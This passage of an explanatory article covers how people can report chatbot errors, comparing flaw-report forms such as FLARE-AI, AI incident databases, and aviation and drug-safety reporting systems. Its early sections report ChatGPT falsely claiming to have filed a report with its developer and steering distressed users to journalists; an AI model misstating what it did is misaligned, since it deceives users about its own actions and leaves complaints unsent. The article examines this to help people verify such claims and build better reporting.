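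Four days later, in *Behind the Blog* (2026), a column he writes with Samantha Cole and Joseph Cox, Koebler reported that even more such e-mails had arrived since the article. In some of the conversations he had seen, ChatGPT also recommended lawyers or academic researchers. The New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill had earlier found that ChatGPT was sending people caught up in conspiracy theories or psychological distress to her, and describing her as "empathetic" and "grounded", according to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*.

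These recipients exist, and Koebler notes that some of the tips are of public concern. But a journalist cannot restore an Instagram account or repair a phone connection. The senders lose time they could have spent on an appeal or a formal complaint, and the journalists have to sort the serious tips from the rest. Koebler partly blames large technology companies, which make it nearly impossible to reach a human. ChatGPT's answer to the man in Russia was poor, but his question may not have had a good answer.

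### Whether current models still make the claim

When Nolan asked OpenAI about Adler's findings, the company said Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. It listed changes meant to help people in distress, including referrals to professional help and reminders to take breaks, but did not mention false claims about reporting.

No published test seems to measure how often current models claim to have filed a report. Such a test would take little effort. A researcher could give a chatbot a false answer to defend and no reporting tool, then ask it to notify the developer. Any claim to have done so would be false, so the researcher wouldn't need to check facts as the researchers did with the voting answers. The test should include long conversations and upset users, because a model that answers correctly in its first reply may not after three weeks. The 404 Media cases show only that ChatGPT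 was still giving bad advice about where to take a complaint in October 2026.

A chatbot's claim that it has filed a report is also harder to dismiss on sight now that chatbots have more real tools. On October 28, 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced that some paying users in the United States could exchange text messages with their "dot", an assistant within ChatGPT that can also text them first. These messages do leave the chat window, but according to the notes, the dot can text only its own user, so it could not use this function to send a complaint to OpenAI's staff.

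### How to check that a report exists

Asking the chatbot for proof does not work, as Brooks discovered. A user can check the claim in four steps:

1. Look for a visible tool call. Many apps display a label or an expandable box when the model uses a tool, such as a web search. The app must produce this sign, since the model can write "report submitted" in bold type without any tool. Then open the box if possible, because the tool may only have searched for a help page.
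2. Ask for a case number and use it somewhere else. A model can invent a number as easily as a dose, so the number counts only if the company's support team or website recognises it.
3. Wait for confirmation from outside the chat, such as an e-mail from the company's own domain or an entry in the user's account. Even this usually proves only that the report has arrived, and someone may still have to read it.
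4. Find the function in the company's help pages or release notes. A company that had built a way for its chatbot to contact staff would have good reason to document it, since it would send private conversations to them.

Adler needed only the last kind of check, and he made it by asking OpenAI directly, but most users cannot count on an answer from the company. If the claim fails these checks, it is sensible to assume that nobody has received a report and to use one of the company's own forms. Asking a second chatbot will not help much. Gemini could tell Brooks that his mathematics was implausible, but it had no access to ChatGPT's tools or OpenAI's records.

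### What an accurate answer would contain

Suppose the parent corrects the dose and asks the chatbot to tell its developer. The reply should first withdraw the wrong figure and ask whether the child has taken any of the medicine. If so, it should direct the parent to a poison centre or emergency service. It could then say, "I can't send a report from this chat, and I can't see whether an automatic system has flagged it." The reply should name a route that does exist, such as the thumbs-down button or the developer's form, and add that the company may not respond. If the model's instructions do not describe the current menus, linking to the help page is safer than guessing where the option is.

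The chatbot could also offer to draft the report, provided that the draft keeps to the question, the answer and what happened afterwards. Captain NORBERTA's press release shows what a draft can turn into. If a chatbot does have a working reporting tool, which a later section considers, it should tell the parent what it sent and to whom, and pass on the tool's case number. It should still not promise that someone will read the report, because that depends on people it cannot observe.

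## What a usable report contains and where it should be sent

A report about a chatbot's answer is useful only if it contains what the recipient needs and goes to someone who can act on it. Existing forms differ widely in the information they collect and what happens to a report afterwards.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems before designing FLARE-AI, a web form for reporting flaws in any general-purpose AI system. Four of the 12 belong to AI developers, two of them to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google. Most of the others belong to security organisations or to databases of AI failures. The researchers recorded what each system accepts, how many fields its form has and whether the recipient shares reports, then compared the forms field by field.

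Only three of the 12 allow anonymous reports. Nine have a way to make reports public, and eight coordinate with other organisations. OpenAI's security form has the fewest fields, at 7, and the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has the most, at 53. The table shows some of the forms, including those of two US bodies that handle security flaws, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

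| Form | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security flaws | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, content | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| Anthropic, security flaws | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
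| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | Yes |

A ChatGPT user who wants to report a wrong dose would most likely end up at OpenAI's content form. The form doesn't allow anonymous reports, and the survey found no process for sharing reports or making them public. The form also collected fewer kinds of information than any other in the survey.

Most forms have a field for the model's name and little else about the system. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the user's location (because laws differ) and whether the user went through a website, an app, the API or another company's product. Recipients also want to know whether the flaw is already public because that helps them decide what to handle first, but only CERT/CC and Google ask.

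### Short forms and long forms

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, security bodies, incident databases and universities. People who file reports wanted few questions and warned that many required fields would deter others. Recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce a problem and pass it to the right team. Both demands are reasonable, but a single fixed form can hardly satisfy both.

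But a longer form doesn't always produce more information. Some of the academics objected to a question about what had caused the flaw, because an outsider usually can't tell whether the fault lies in the training data or the system prompt. If the field is required, the person will guess, and the recipient may mistake the guess for a fact. The designers therefore added an "unknown" option to fields that need specialist knowledge.

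Sidhu and colleagues propose reporting in stages. An initial report would ask only for what the person can reasonably provide, and would mark entries as known, estimated or unknown. Follow-up and final reports would add detail under the same case number. This works only if the recipient issues case numbers and can reach the person again, which is difficult when the report is anonymous.

The evidence that people complete short forms more often is weaker than the agreement among experts suggests. Longpre and colleagues did not measure how many people abandon each form, and they leave FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates to future research. The 49 experts did not include a group of ordinary chatbot users, and the people who tried early versions on real flaws were security researchers, so a worried parent might give up much sooner than they did.

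### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI keeps the form short by showing only the questions that apply to the case. The first of its eight steps has three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question stops the submission and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing such material can be a crime.

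The other two answers determine which of four types the report is: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. A parent whose child fell ill from a dose the chatbot invented would answer "yes" to harm and "no" to bad intent, and would presumably get the form for a real-world incident, which has no questions about an attacker's methods.

The second step asks for the affected system and optional contact details. The later steps collect the impact, a description and any evidence. The designers moved the impact categories ahead of the description to guide what people write. They also split severity into harm to individuals and harm to society. For example, a wrong registration deadline deprives one voter of one vote, but it could matter a great deal if thousands of voters receive it.

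The FLARE-AI form requires six fields: a reporter identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and a timestamp. People who want to say more can fill in up to 30. The form also reuses earlier answers. For instance, once someone has named a chatbot, the form shows which of the company's policies the flaw may violate.

In the eighth step, the person downloads the finished report and chooses who should receive it. The file uses JSON, a text format that labels every entry so that software can read it, or JSON-LD, which adds links to related records, such as the developer's page about the model. FLARE-AI uses these labels to suggest sending the report to the developer if it names a model, to CERT/CC if it describes a security flaw, and to the incident databases if harm has already happened. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.

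Sending one report to several recipients makes most sense for jailbreaks, because a prompt that defeats one company's safety rules often defeats another's. Filling in separate forms to warn a dozen organisations could take a researcher a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). The case for sending a report widely is weaker when one model invented a wrong dose, since another model may well answer correctly. But if the dose came from a website, any chatbot that searches the web could repeat it.

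### What worked at launch

FLARE-AI opened to the public as a demo on July 1, 2026. The research paper describes automatic delivery to a choice of dozens of developers, agencies and databases, but the launch announcement said that delivery was "not fully active" and reached only a few organisations that had agreed to take part. For the rest, the last step gave users a list of suggested recipients and a file to download. The project does not appear to have announced full delivery, so it is safer to download the file and also use the developer's own form.

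One of the recipients connected to FLARE-AI is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which can receive reports through VINCE, its platform for coordinating responses to security flaws. Specialists review each report and, if it warrants action, contact the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also assign the flaw a CVE number, an identifier used by security teams worldwide. This process suits an attack that works on many products, but it's unclear what the centre would do with a report that a chatbot gave a wrong dose.

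In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, also said that such a system may attract large numbers of minor reports and that it needs the backing of a credible organisation. Routing could make the first problem worse, because ten teams would have to sort a careless report sent to ten recipients. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 might provide the backing. It would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to develop standards for AI flaw reports and maintain a central database of them.

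### The 2025 proposal behind it

FLARE-AI carries out part of the plan in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which called for a standard flaw report, disclosure programmes that accept more than security holes, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone concerned. The paper also called for companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who test AI systems in good faith. Its definition of a flaw was broad enough to include hallucinations, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, whereas most bug bounties exclude them.

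The plan also included a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports, forward them and decide how long to keep sensitive ones from the public. FLARE-AI provides the standard report and an early version of the routing, but it has no staff to do these jobs. The person who files a report chooses the recipients, and each recipient decides separately what to do.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel propose a standard report that includes how often the bad output appears. This matters because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model gives a dangerous dose in 5% of new chats. A developer who asks the question 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing the error (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and might close the case as impossible to reproduce. With 60 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%. A report with the exact wording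 of the question and a count such as "2 of 10 new chats" is therefore much more useful than one with only "it gets doses wrong".

### What an investigator needs beyond the user's account

Even an accurate account from the user rarely explains why the chatbot was wrong. The model may have learned a false figure in training. A search may have returned a page about older children, or the pharmacy's instructions to the model may have contained an outdated table. Each cause needs a different fix, and a screenshot of the answer doesn't show which one was responsible.

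Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out the information that could separate such causes. They wrote about agents, but most of it applies equally to a chatbot that can search the web. Together with the access route that developers asked for, an investigator needs:

- the exact model version, and a record of recent changes to it, to see whether an update introduced the error
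- the access route, which shows whose instructions and safeguards applied
- the settings, such as the temperature (how much randomness the model uses) and the random seed, so that someone can rerun the conversation under the same conditions
- the system prompt
- the tool calls and their results, including any web pages that the model read
- a log of all inputs and outputs with their times, including any reasoning that the model wrote before it answered

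The written reasoning might show, for instance, that the model read a weight in kilograms as pounds. This evidence is useful but not conclusive on its own, because written reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer.

The user can usually say how they accessed the system and perhaps which model it used. The developer or deployer holds most of the other details, some of which are private or commercially sensitive. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that a report include the version, non-sensitive settings and basic facts about the tools, with private details removed from any logs. Developers and deployers would keep the complete logs and show them to investigators on request.

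Developers might not keep conversation logs for long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed to store nothing for some approved customers unless the law required it. Someone who waits six weeks to report a problem may hold the only remaining copy of the conversation. It helps to save the conversation immediately and note its ID if the app shows one, because OpenAI can use the ID to find the matching logs.

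### A sample report

The following invented report continues the example of the pharmacy's app and assumes that the parent gave the dose. Most of its fields come from Sidhu and colleagues' template, with a few added for the access route, the tool calls and the repeated tests. The recipient would add a case number and the date of submission.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Report type | Initial report | Known |
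| Reporter | The user, who is the child's parent; reachable by e-mail | Known |
| Product and access route | Chat assistant in a pharmacy's Android app, version 4.2 | Known |
| Intended use | Answering customers' questions about products | Estimated |
| Model | A language model from another company, named on the app's help page | Known |
| Model version and settings | The app does not show them | Unknown |
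| Start of incident | November 14, 2026, 21:40, Central European Time | Known |
| Detection | November 15, around 01:00, when a hospital doctor read the package | Estimated |
| End of incident | The app may still be giving this dose | Unknown |
| Question | "How much of this syrup can I give my two-year-old? She weighs 12 kilos." The chat also contained the syrup's name and strength. | Known |
| Answer | "15 ml every six hours", with no advice to check the package | Known |
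| Correct information | The package gives 5 ml as the highest single dose at this age | Known |
| What the user did | Gave one dose of 15 ml at about 21:50 | Estimated |
| Harm | The child vomited and became drowsy, spent one night in hospital and recovered | Known |
| Link between answer and harm | The doctor thought the dose was the likely cause, but the child was already ill | Estimated |
| Tool calls | The app showed no sign of a web search | Unknown |
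| Repeated tests | The same question in 10 new chats on November 16 gave 15 ml twice | Known |
| Other people harmed | No information | Unknown |
| Suspected cause | Possibly a dose meant for an older child | Estimated |
| Reports elsewhere | Sent to the pharmacy and the developer; not published | Known |
| Evidence | Screenshots, conversation ID, photo of the package | Known |

In this report, "unknown" marks details for the recipient to look up. For example, the parent can't see the model version, but the pharmacy may be able to find it with the conversation ID. "Estimated" separates the parent's theory about the cause from what the parent saw. The report leaves out the child's name, the hospital and the rest of the chat because nobody needs them to start checking the answer.

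The report should go first to the pharmacy and the developer, because they can change what the app says. The pharmacy could stop the assistant from answering dosage questions the same day. The developer could look for the same error in other products that use the model. If only the developer receives the report, it may not know what instructions the pharmacy gave the model.

### Public databases as recipients

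A public database can keep a record that people outside the company can read, but it cannot correct the app. Three databases collect AI incidents across companies, but none is well suited to a private report like the parent's.

The AI Incident Database invites people to submit an event even if they are unsure whether it qualifies. However, its form asks for the web address, title and author of a source, according to its editorial guide. A parent who has only screenshots would probably first have to publish an account or persuade a journalist to write one. If a submitted event is already in the database, editors add the source to the existing entry.

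The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository, run by independent researchers, also accepts submissions from the public. It defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", so the parent's case would not count until someone publicised it.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers its cases from news articles. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD was developing a way for people to submit incidents directly. It had not opened a public form when Longpre and colleagues surveyed it in 2025.

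SAFE, a system for sharing AI incidents and near misses across the industry, may become another place to send reports. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, introduced it in August 2026 (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*).

The existing collections are large. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the three databases, removed duplicates and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. The OECD's monitor supplied 6,129 of them, and the other two databases supplied the remaining 2,872.

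Companies rarely respond publicly to entries in the AI Incident Database. Richards, Benn and Zilka examined 962 of its incidents in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). The database's editors began recording official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, but only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had one. Companies are also unlikely to volunteer incidents to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found 33 cases in which the company had reported the incident itself. These filings are meant to warn investors about financial risks, though, so a company that left out one child's overdose could still have reported it to a health authority.

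### What news coverage leaves out

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters that an incident usually has to pass before it enters a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as a cause, make a record that survives, and pass it to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up that report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

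Nobody knows what share of incidents passes each filter, and it surely differs by type of harm. Sudden, dramatic events with English-speaking victims who speak out are the most likely to pass. The overdose in the sample report is sudden and has a clear victim, but it probably wouldn't reach the databases if the family told only the pharmacy.

Gradual harm is especially hard to capture because there may be no single event to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from the three databases and warned that the databases probably undercount problems such as growing dependence on a chatbot. All the descriptions came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none included a child's own account.

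News reports also rarely contain the logs, model version or tool calls that would show why an answer was wrong. Richards and colleagues accept that this makes the AI Incident Database a poor equivalent of an aviation safety database, in which specialist investigators explain what failed. They still find it valuable as a record of how companies, victims and lawmakers react to AI failures.

Counts from these databases need similar care. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the monitor's news reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. The share for child safety, for example, can rise because children are suffering more harm, because journalists have become more interested in it, or because coverage of other themes has declined.

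## How aviation, medicine and other industries collect reports

Journalists rarely cover near misses, so safety specialists in aviation and medicine collect reports directly from the people involved. In the United States, a pilot who nearly hits another aircraft can write to NASA, and a patient who falls ill after taking a new drug can write to the drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Proposals for an AI reporting system more often cite the pilots' system, but a parent who got the wrong dosage advice from a chatbot is more like the patient.

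### Why pilots write to NASA

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing such a warning to other airlines.

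The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, responded with a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, which gives them good reason to keep quiet about mistakes. It therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but does not regulate airlines, to receive and analyse the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976. The FAA pays for most of the work and NASA pays for the director, which is meant to protect the system's independence, according to NASA (2017).

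Anyone may file a report with ASRS, though most reports come from people who work in aviation. ASRS received 11,992 reports in June 2026, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). Airline and air taxi pilots sent 48% of them, flight attendants sent 17%, and general aviation pilots, who mostly fly private and business aircraft, sent 16%. Controllers, dispatchers and mechanics sent a few hundred each.

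ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023. Its monthly intake now generally exceeds 10,000, which would come to more than 120,000 a year.

### From a form to an alert

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe what happens to a report:

1. The reporter fills in a form, online or on paper. Their name and contact details go on an identification strip, separate from the account of the event.
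2. Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how to process it. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They combine several reports of one event into a single record.
3. If the report describes a current danger, the analysts send an alert, without names, to an organisation that can correct it.
4. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up details.
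5. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts delete anything else that might identify the reporter or other people in the account.
6. The most useful reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

A report is therefore confidential at first, because NASA knows who sent it, and becomes anonymous once the strip has gone back.

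NASA issued only 35 alerts in June 2026, or about one for every 340 reports it received that month. An alert can lead to a quick, concrete fix. After one about confusing taxiway markings in Los Angeles, the airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. Another was about a discrepancy between two navigation charts, which the FAA then arranged to correct. Reports that don't lead to alerts are still used in research and in a monthly newsletter where pilots read about each other's mistakes.

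NASA does not verify the reports and cannot order anyone to act on them. In a report NASA published in August 2026, a controller described a small aircraft crossing the path of a jet landing at Teterboro, near New York. The controller wrote, "I am begging, absolutely begging someone" to review that approach, and added that controllers had been complaining about it for years.

The collision of an army helicopter and an airliner over Washington on January 29, 2025, which killed 67 people, shows what can happen when nobody follows up on warnings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that safety data had already shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the FAA did not analyse the data sufficiently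 or act in time. It had also failed to act on recommendations from local controllers.

NASA concedes that no one can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented. But it credits the reports with a considerable part in the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential tasks and talk during critical phases of flight.

### The terms of a pilot's protection

A pilot who reports a mistake to ASRS gets two kinds of protection. First, the FAA does not use the report, or information derived from it, to punish anyone. But the FAA might learn about the same mistake from another source, such as a controller. In that case it may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the case meets all four of the following conditions, which the FAA sets out:

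- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in any enforcement action during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent a report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

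The stamped strip proves that the pilot filed a report, so removing it and returning it to the pilot makes the report anonymous and gives the pilot a record worth keeping. The filing deadline encourages people to write while they still remember the details.

Neither protection covers every report. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, without removing the names. ASRS is therefore mainly a system for near misses and hazards, since a pilot who hits another aircraft cannot safely report it. This limits what AI companies could borrow from ASRS, because many of the cases people most want them to report involve actual harm.

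### Company programmes, and a copy that struggled

ASRS is one of several places where US aviation workers can report problems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, counts at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of workers. In the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report to a programme at their own company, such as an airline or repair station. The aim is to find what the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) calls potential precursors to accidents. The FAA also offers these employees limited immunity, and Wei and Heim note that labour unions help run the programmes.

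An airline that receives a report directly can change its own procedures quickly, while ASRS can warn the whole industry. Companies can send copies of their internal reports to NASA, so employees don't have to choose between the two. Before the TWA crash, the industry had no such system for sharing one airline's internal reports with the others.

The number of reports can be hard to interpret, even in a well-run programme. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs an ASAP for smaller operators and received 1,072 reports from 292 members in the first half of 2025. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) attributes the fall to the season, better training and better compliance, but adds that members may have become less likely to report problems.

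The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS with much less success. NASA also ran its system for reporting near misses, so having a neutral operator was evidently not enough to make such a system succeed. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies took part, according to Wei and Heim, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute part of ASRS's success to the FAA involving the industry early in its design.

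### How the FDA finds a dangerous drug

In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had sold without any safety testing. The next year Congress began requiring drug companies to provide evidence that their medicines were safe, and in 1962 it began requiring them to report adverse reactions to the FDA.

Manufacturers must still report serious reactions they learn of, while doctors, pharmacists and patients may report them voluntarily through MedWatch, the FDA's reporting programme. Reports about drugs go into a public database, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) compared 11 US reporting systems. They list protection from civil liability for health workers who report voluntarily and for people who report to ASRS, although the FAA's circular offers protection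 only from the FAA's own penalties. In a survey of physicians that Wei and Heim cite, 72% said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

A patient who takes a new drug and then develops liver failure rarely knows whether the drug was responsible. One report is therefore weak evidence, but thousands may contain a pattern. A common method is to compare how often a reaction appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all the others:

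ratio = (share of this drug's reports that mention the reaction) ÷ (share of other drugs' reports that mention it)

Suppose 3% of reports about a new drug mention liver failure (30 of 1,000), compared with 0.5% of reports about other drugs (1,000 of 200,000). The ratio is 6, high enough to count as a signal that needs a closer look. It doesn't prove that the drug causes liver failure, because doctors may prescribe it mainly to people whose livers are already failing. Specialists then have to read the individual cases and look for other evidence, such as medical records that include patients who took the drug and stayed well.

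This method can work even when most reactions go unreported. If doctors report one case in 20, whatever the drug or reaction, every count shrinks by the same factor and the ratio stays at 6. But if a news story makes them twice as likely to report liver failure after this drug, the ratio nearly doubles even though the drug is no more dangerous than before.

Like the AI incident databases, FAERS cannot show how often harm occurs, partly because it doesn't record how many people took the drug without trouble. Gailmard and colleagues warn that voluntary systems can suffer from under-reporting even when they protect the reporter, and that the size of a risk is hard to judge from reports without base rates.

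The database is public, so outside researchers can help. Since 1998, academics in a project called RADAR have investigated individual cases and found harmful reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials had missed. Gailmard and colleagues add that the project found such reactions faster than the FDA did alone.

### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim examined reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe any reporting system by seven design choices. The table shows these choices for ASRS and for the OpenAI form a ChatGPT user would most likely reach.

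| Choice | Options | ASRS | OpenAI's content form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety; holding someone accountable | Learning | Finding content that breaks OpenAI's terms or the law |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies and governments | Mostly aviation workers, to NASA | Users and others, to the developer |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Problems with content; security flaws have a separate form |
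| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mainly hazards and near misses | Any stage, if the content breaks a rule |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary for the user |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, then anonymous | Not anonymous |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts, public database, newsletter | Internal review, with no known process for sharing |

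A "situation" here is a hazard that people are exposed to. A model that tends to invent drug doses is a hazard in the laboratory, and putting it in a pharmacy's app creates a situation.

The choices depend on one another. Anonymous reports are hard to follow up, which matters more if the aim is to hold a company accountable. ASRS can destroy the original reports because nobody needs them for a hearing.

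### Learning and accountability

The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems both help people learn from mistakes and punish those responsible, though in theory one system could do both. A regulator that invites companies to report their own mistakes and then fines them for those mistakes will soon receive fewer reports. A government that wants both learning and accountability may therefore need at least two systems, as in aviation, where NASA collects reports of mistakes and the FAA enforces the rules.

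The FDA is a partial exception, since it receives reports and can also act against an unsafe drug. It can probably do both because a patient who reports a side effect has usually done nothing wrong. The conflict is greatest when the person who knows about a mistake also made it. A chatbot user is normally in the patient's position and can tell a regulator that a chatbot gave a wrong dose without fear of a penalty. A developer could be penalized for what it reports, so a system that depends on developers' voluntary reports would need a different design from one that collects user complaints.

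Mandatory reporting can also make companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, who found that consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report data breaches to the state attorney general. The wording of these laws also matters. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report a breach even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Kesari found that complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% where states closed this loophole.

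Punishment is hardest to justify for near misses, because nobody was hurt, and Wei and Heim describe a consensus that people should be able to report their own near misses without penalty. A system that ignores near misses loses most of its potential reports. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 times as many near misses as harmful events. Applying that ratio to chatbots would be unwise, because hospital staff are trained to notice errors that a chatbot user would miss.

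### Bird strikes and the value of several sources

Pilots, mechanics and airport staff may each find evidence that an aircraft has hit a bird, but none of them finds it every time. Dolbeer's 2015 study, which Wei and Heim cite, estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least 10 others contributed. Employees of the FAA's air traffic organisation supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that someone else had also reported.

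Duplicate reports make incidents harder to count, but they can contain information the first report lacks. If a child's parent and the pharmacy both report the same wrong dose, the parent can describe what happened to the child, and the pharmacy can supply the instructions it gave the model.

Reporting of chatbot errors is unlikely to reach 91%. A chatbot that gives someone the wrong voting deadline leaves no physical evidence, while a bird strike often leaves a dent or remains that someone may find after landing, even if the pilot noticed nothing.

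When there are many channels, people have to know which one to use. According to a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product and reported it told the retailer or service provider. Only 26% told the manufacturer, and 10% told a government agency. If chatbot users behave the same way, many complaints about the pharmacy's app will go to the pharmacy, and the developer will need a way to get them from the pharmacy.

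The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a possible model for AI reporting. It accepts reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then forwards each to the responsible agency. In US cybersecurity, by contrast, 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other. FLARE-AI takes a small step towards the Coast Guard's approach by suggesting recipients for reports.

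### Mandatory reports for a few severe events

Gailmard and colleagues propose a compromise between compulsory and voluntary reporting. At first, the law would require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and malicious behaviour that emerges in a model. The duty would fall mainly on the core developers, who know most about how their systems behave. Users and companies further down the supply chain could report everything else voluntarily.

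Their main reason for starting with a short list is that minor reports can bury serious ones. Officials can extend the list once they know what they can handle. The FDA did this with Sentinel, another of its monitoring programmes, which began with a few kinds of event and expanded later.

A narrow reporting duty needs a precise definition. Wei and Heim describe how car makers exploited vague US rules on safety defects by denying that a defect existed or that it was related to safety. One manufacturer later voluntarily recalled cars for the problems it had disputed. An AI company could similarly classify an overdose as a user's failure to read the package.

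The larger difficulty is that a developer can report only what it learns about, and it often doesn't learn about the harm itself. Compulsory reporting would therefore depend on voluntary reports from people like the parent or the doctor. A duty to report everything the company knows could also give it a reason to avoid learning about harms. Wei and Heim note that firms sometimes keep fewer records when they fear that a court will see them. The rules would have to require developers to accept and examine complaints, as well as report the serious ones they notice. A later section covers the reporting laws that now apply to AI.

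Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal to start with rare, severe events may direct scarce resources towards speculative harms and away from existing ones such as bias.

### What carries over to chatbots

A report in NASA's August 2026 newsletter shows how much a pilot can contribute. A private pilot flying along the Californian coast strayed half a mile into the controlled airspace around Monterey for about a minute. The pilot gave the altitudes and the radio frequency, and attributed the incident to losing track of the airspace, choosing to fly under its outer part instead of over it, and getting no answer from controllers. The pilot also proposed installing a new radio transceiver on a ridge south of Carmel.

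The parent in the sample report could only guess at the cause, and no one would have noticed the error if a doctor had not read the package. A chatbot version of ASRS would therefore need access to the developer's and the pharmacy's records, while ASRS itself can often do without such evidence.

The pilot's reward, immunity from a fine, does not carry over to the parent either, because the parent faces no fine. Immunity could still matter to people whose mistakes contributed to a chatbot's error, such as a pharmacy employee who gave the model an outdated dosage table, an engineer who approved a faulty update, or a doctor who relied on a wrong answer. Like the pilot, they know something an investigator needs and may lose their job or licence if they reveal it. Wei and Heim find that fear of identification and reprisal is a main reason people stay silent, and that it can persist even when a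 reporting system is anonymous.

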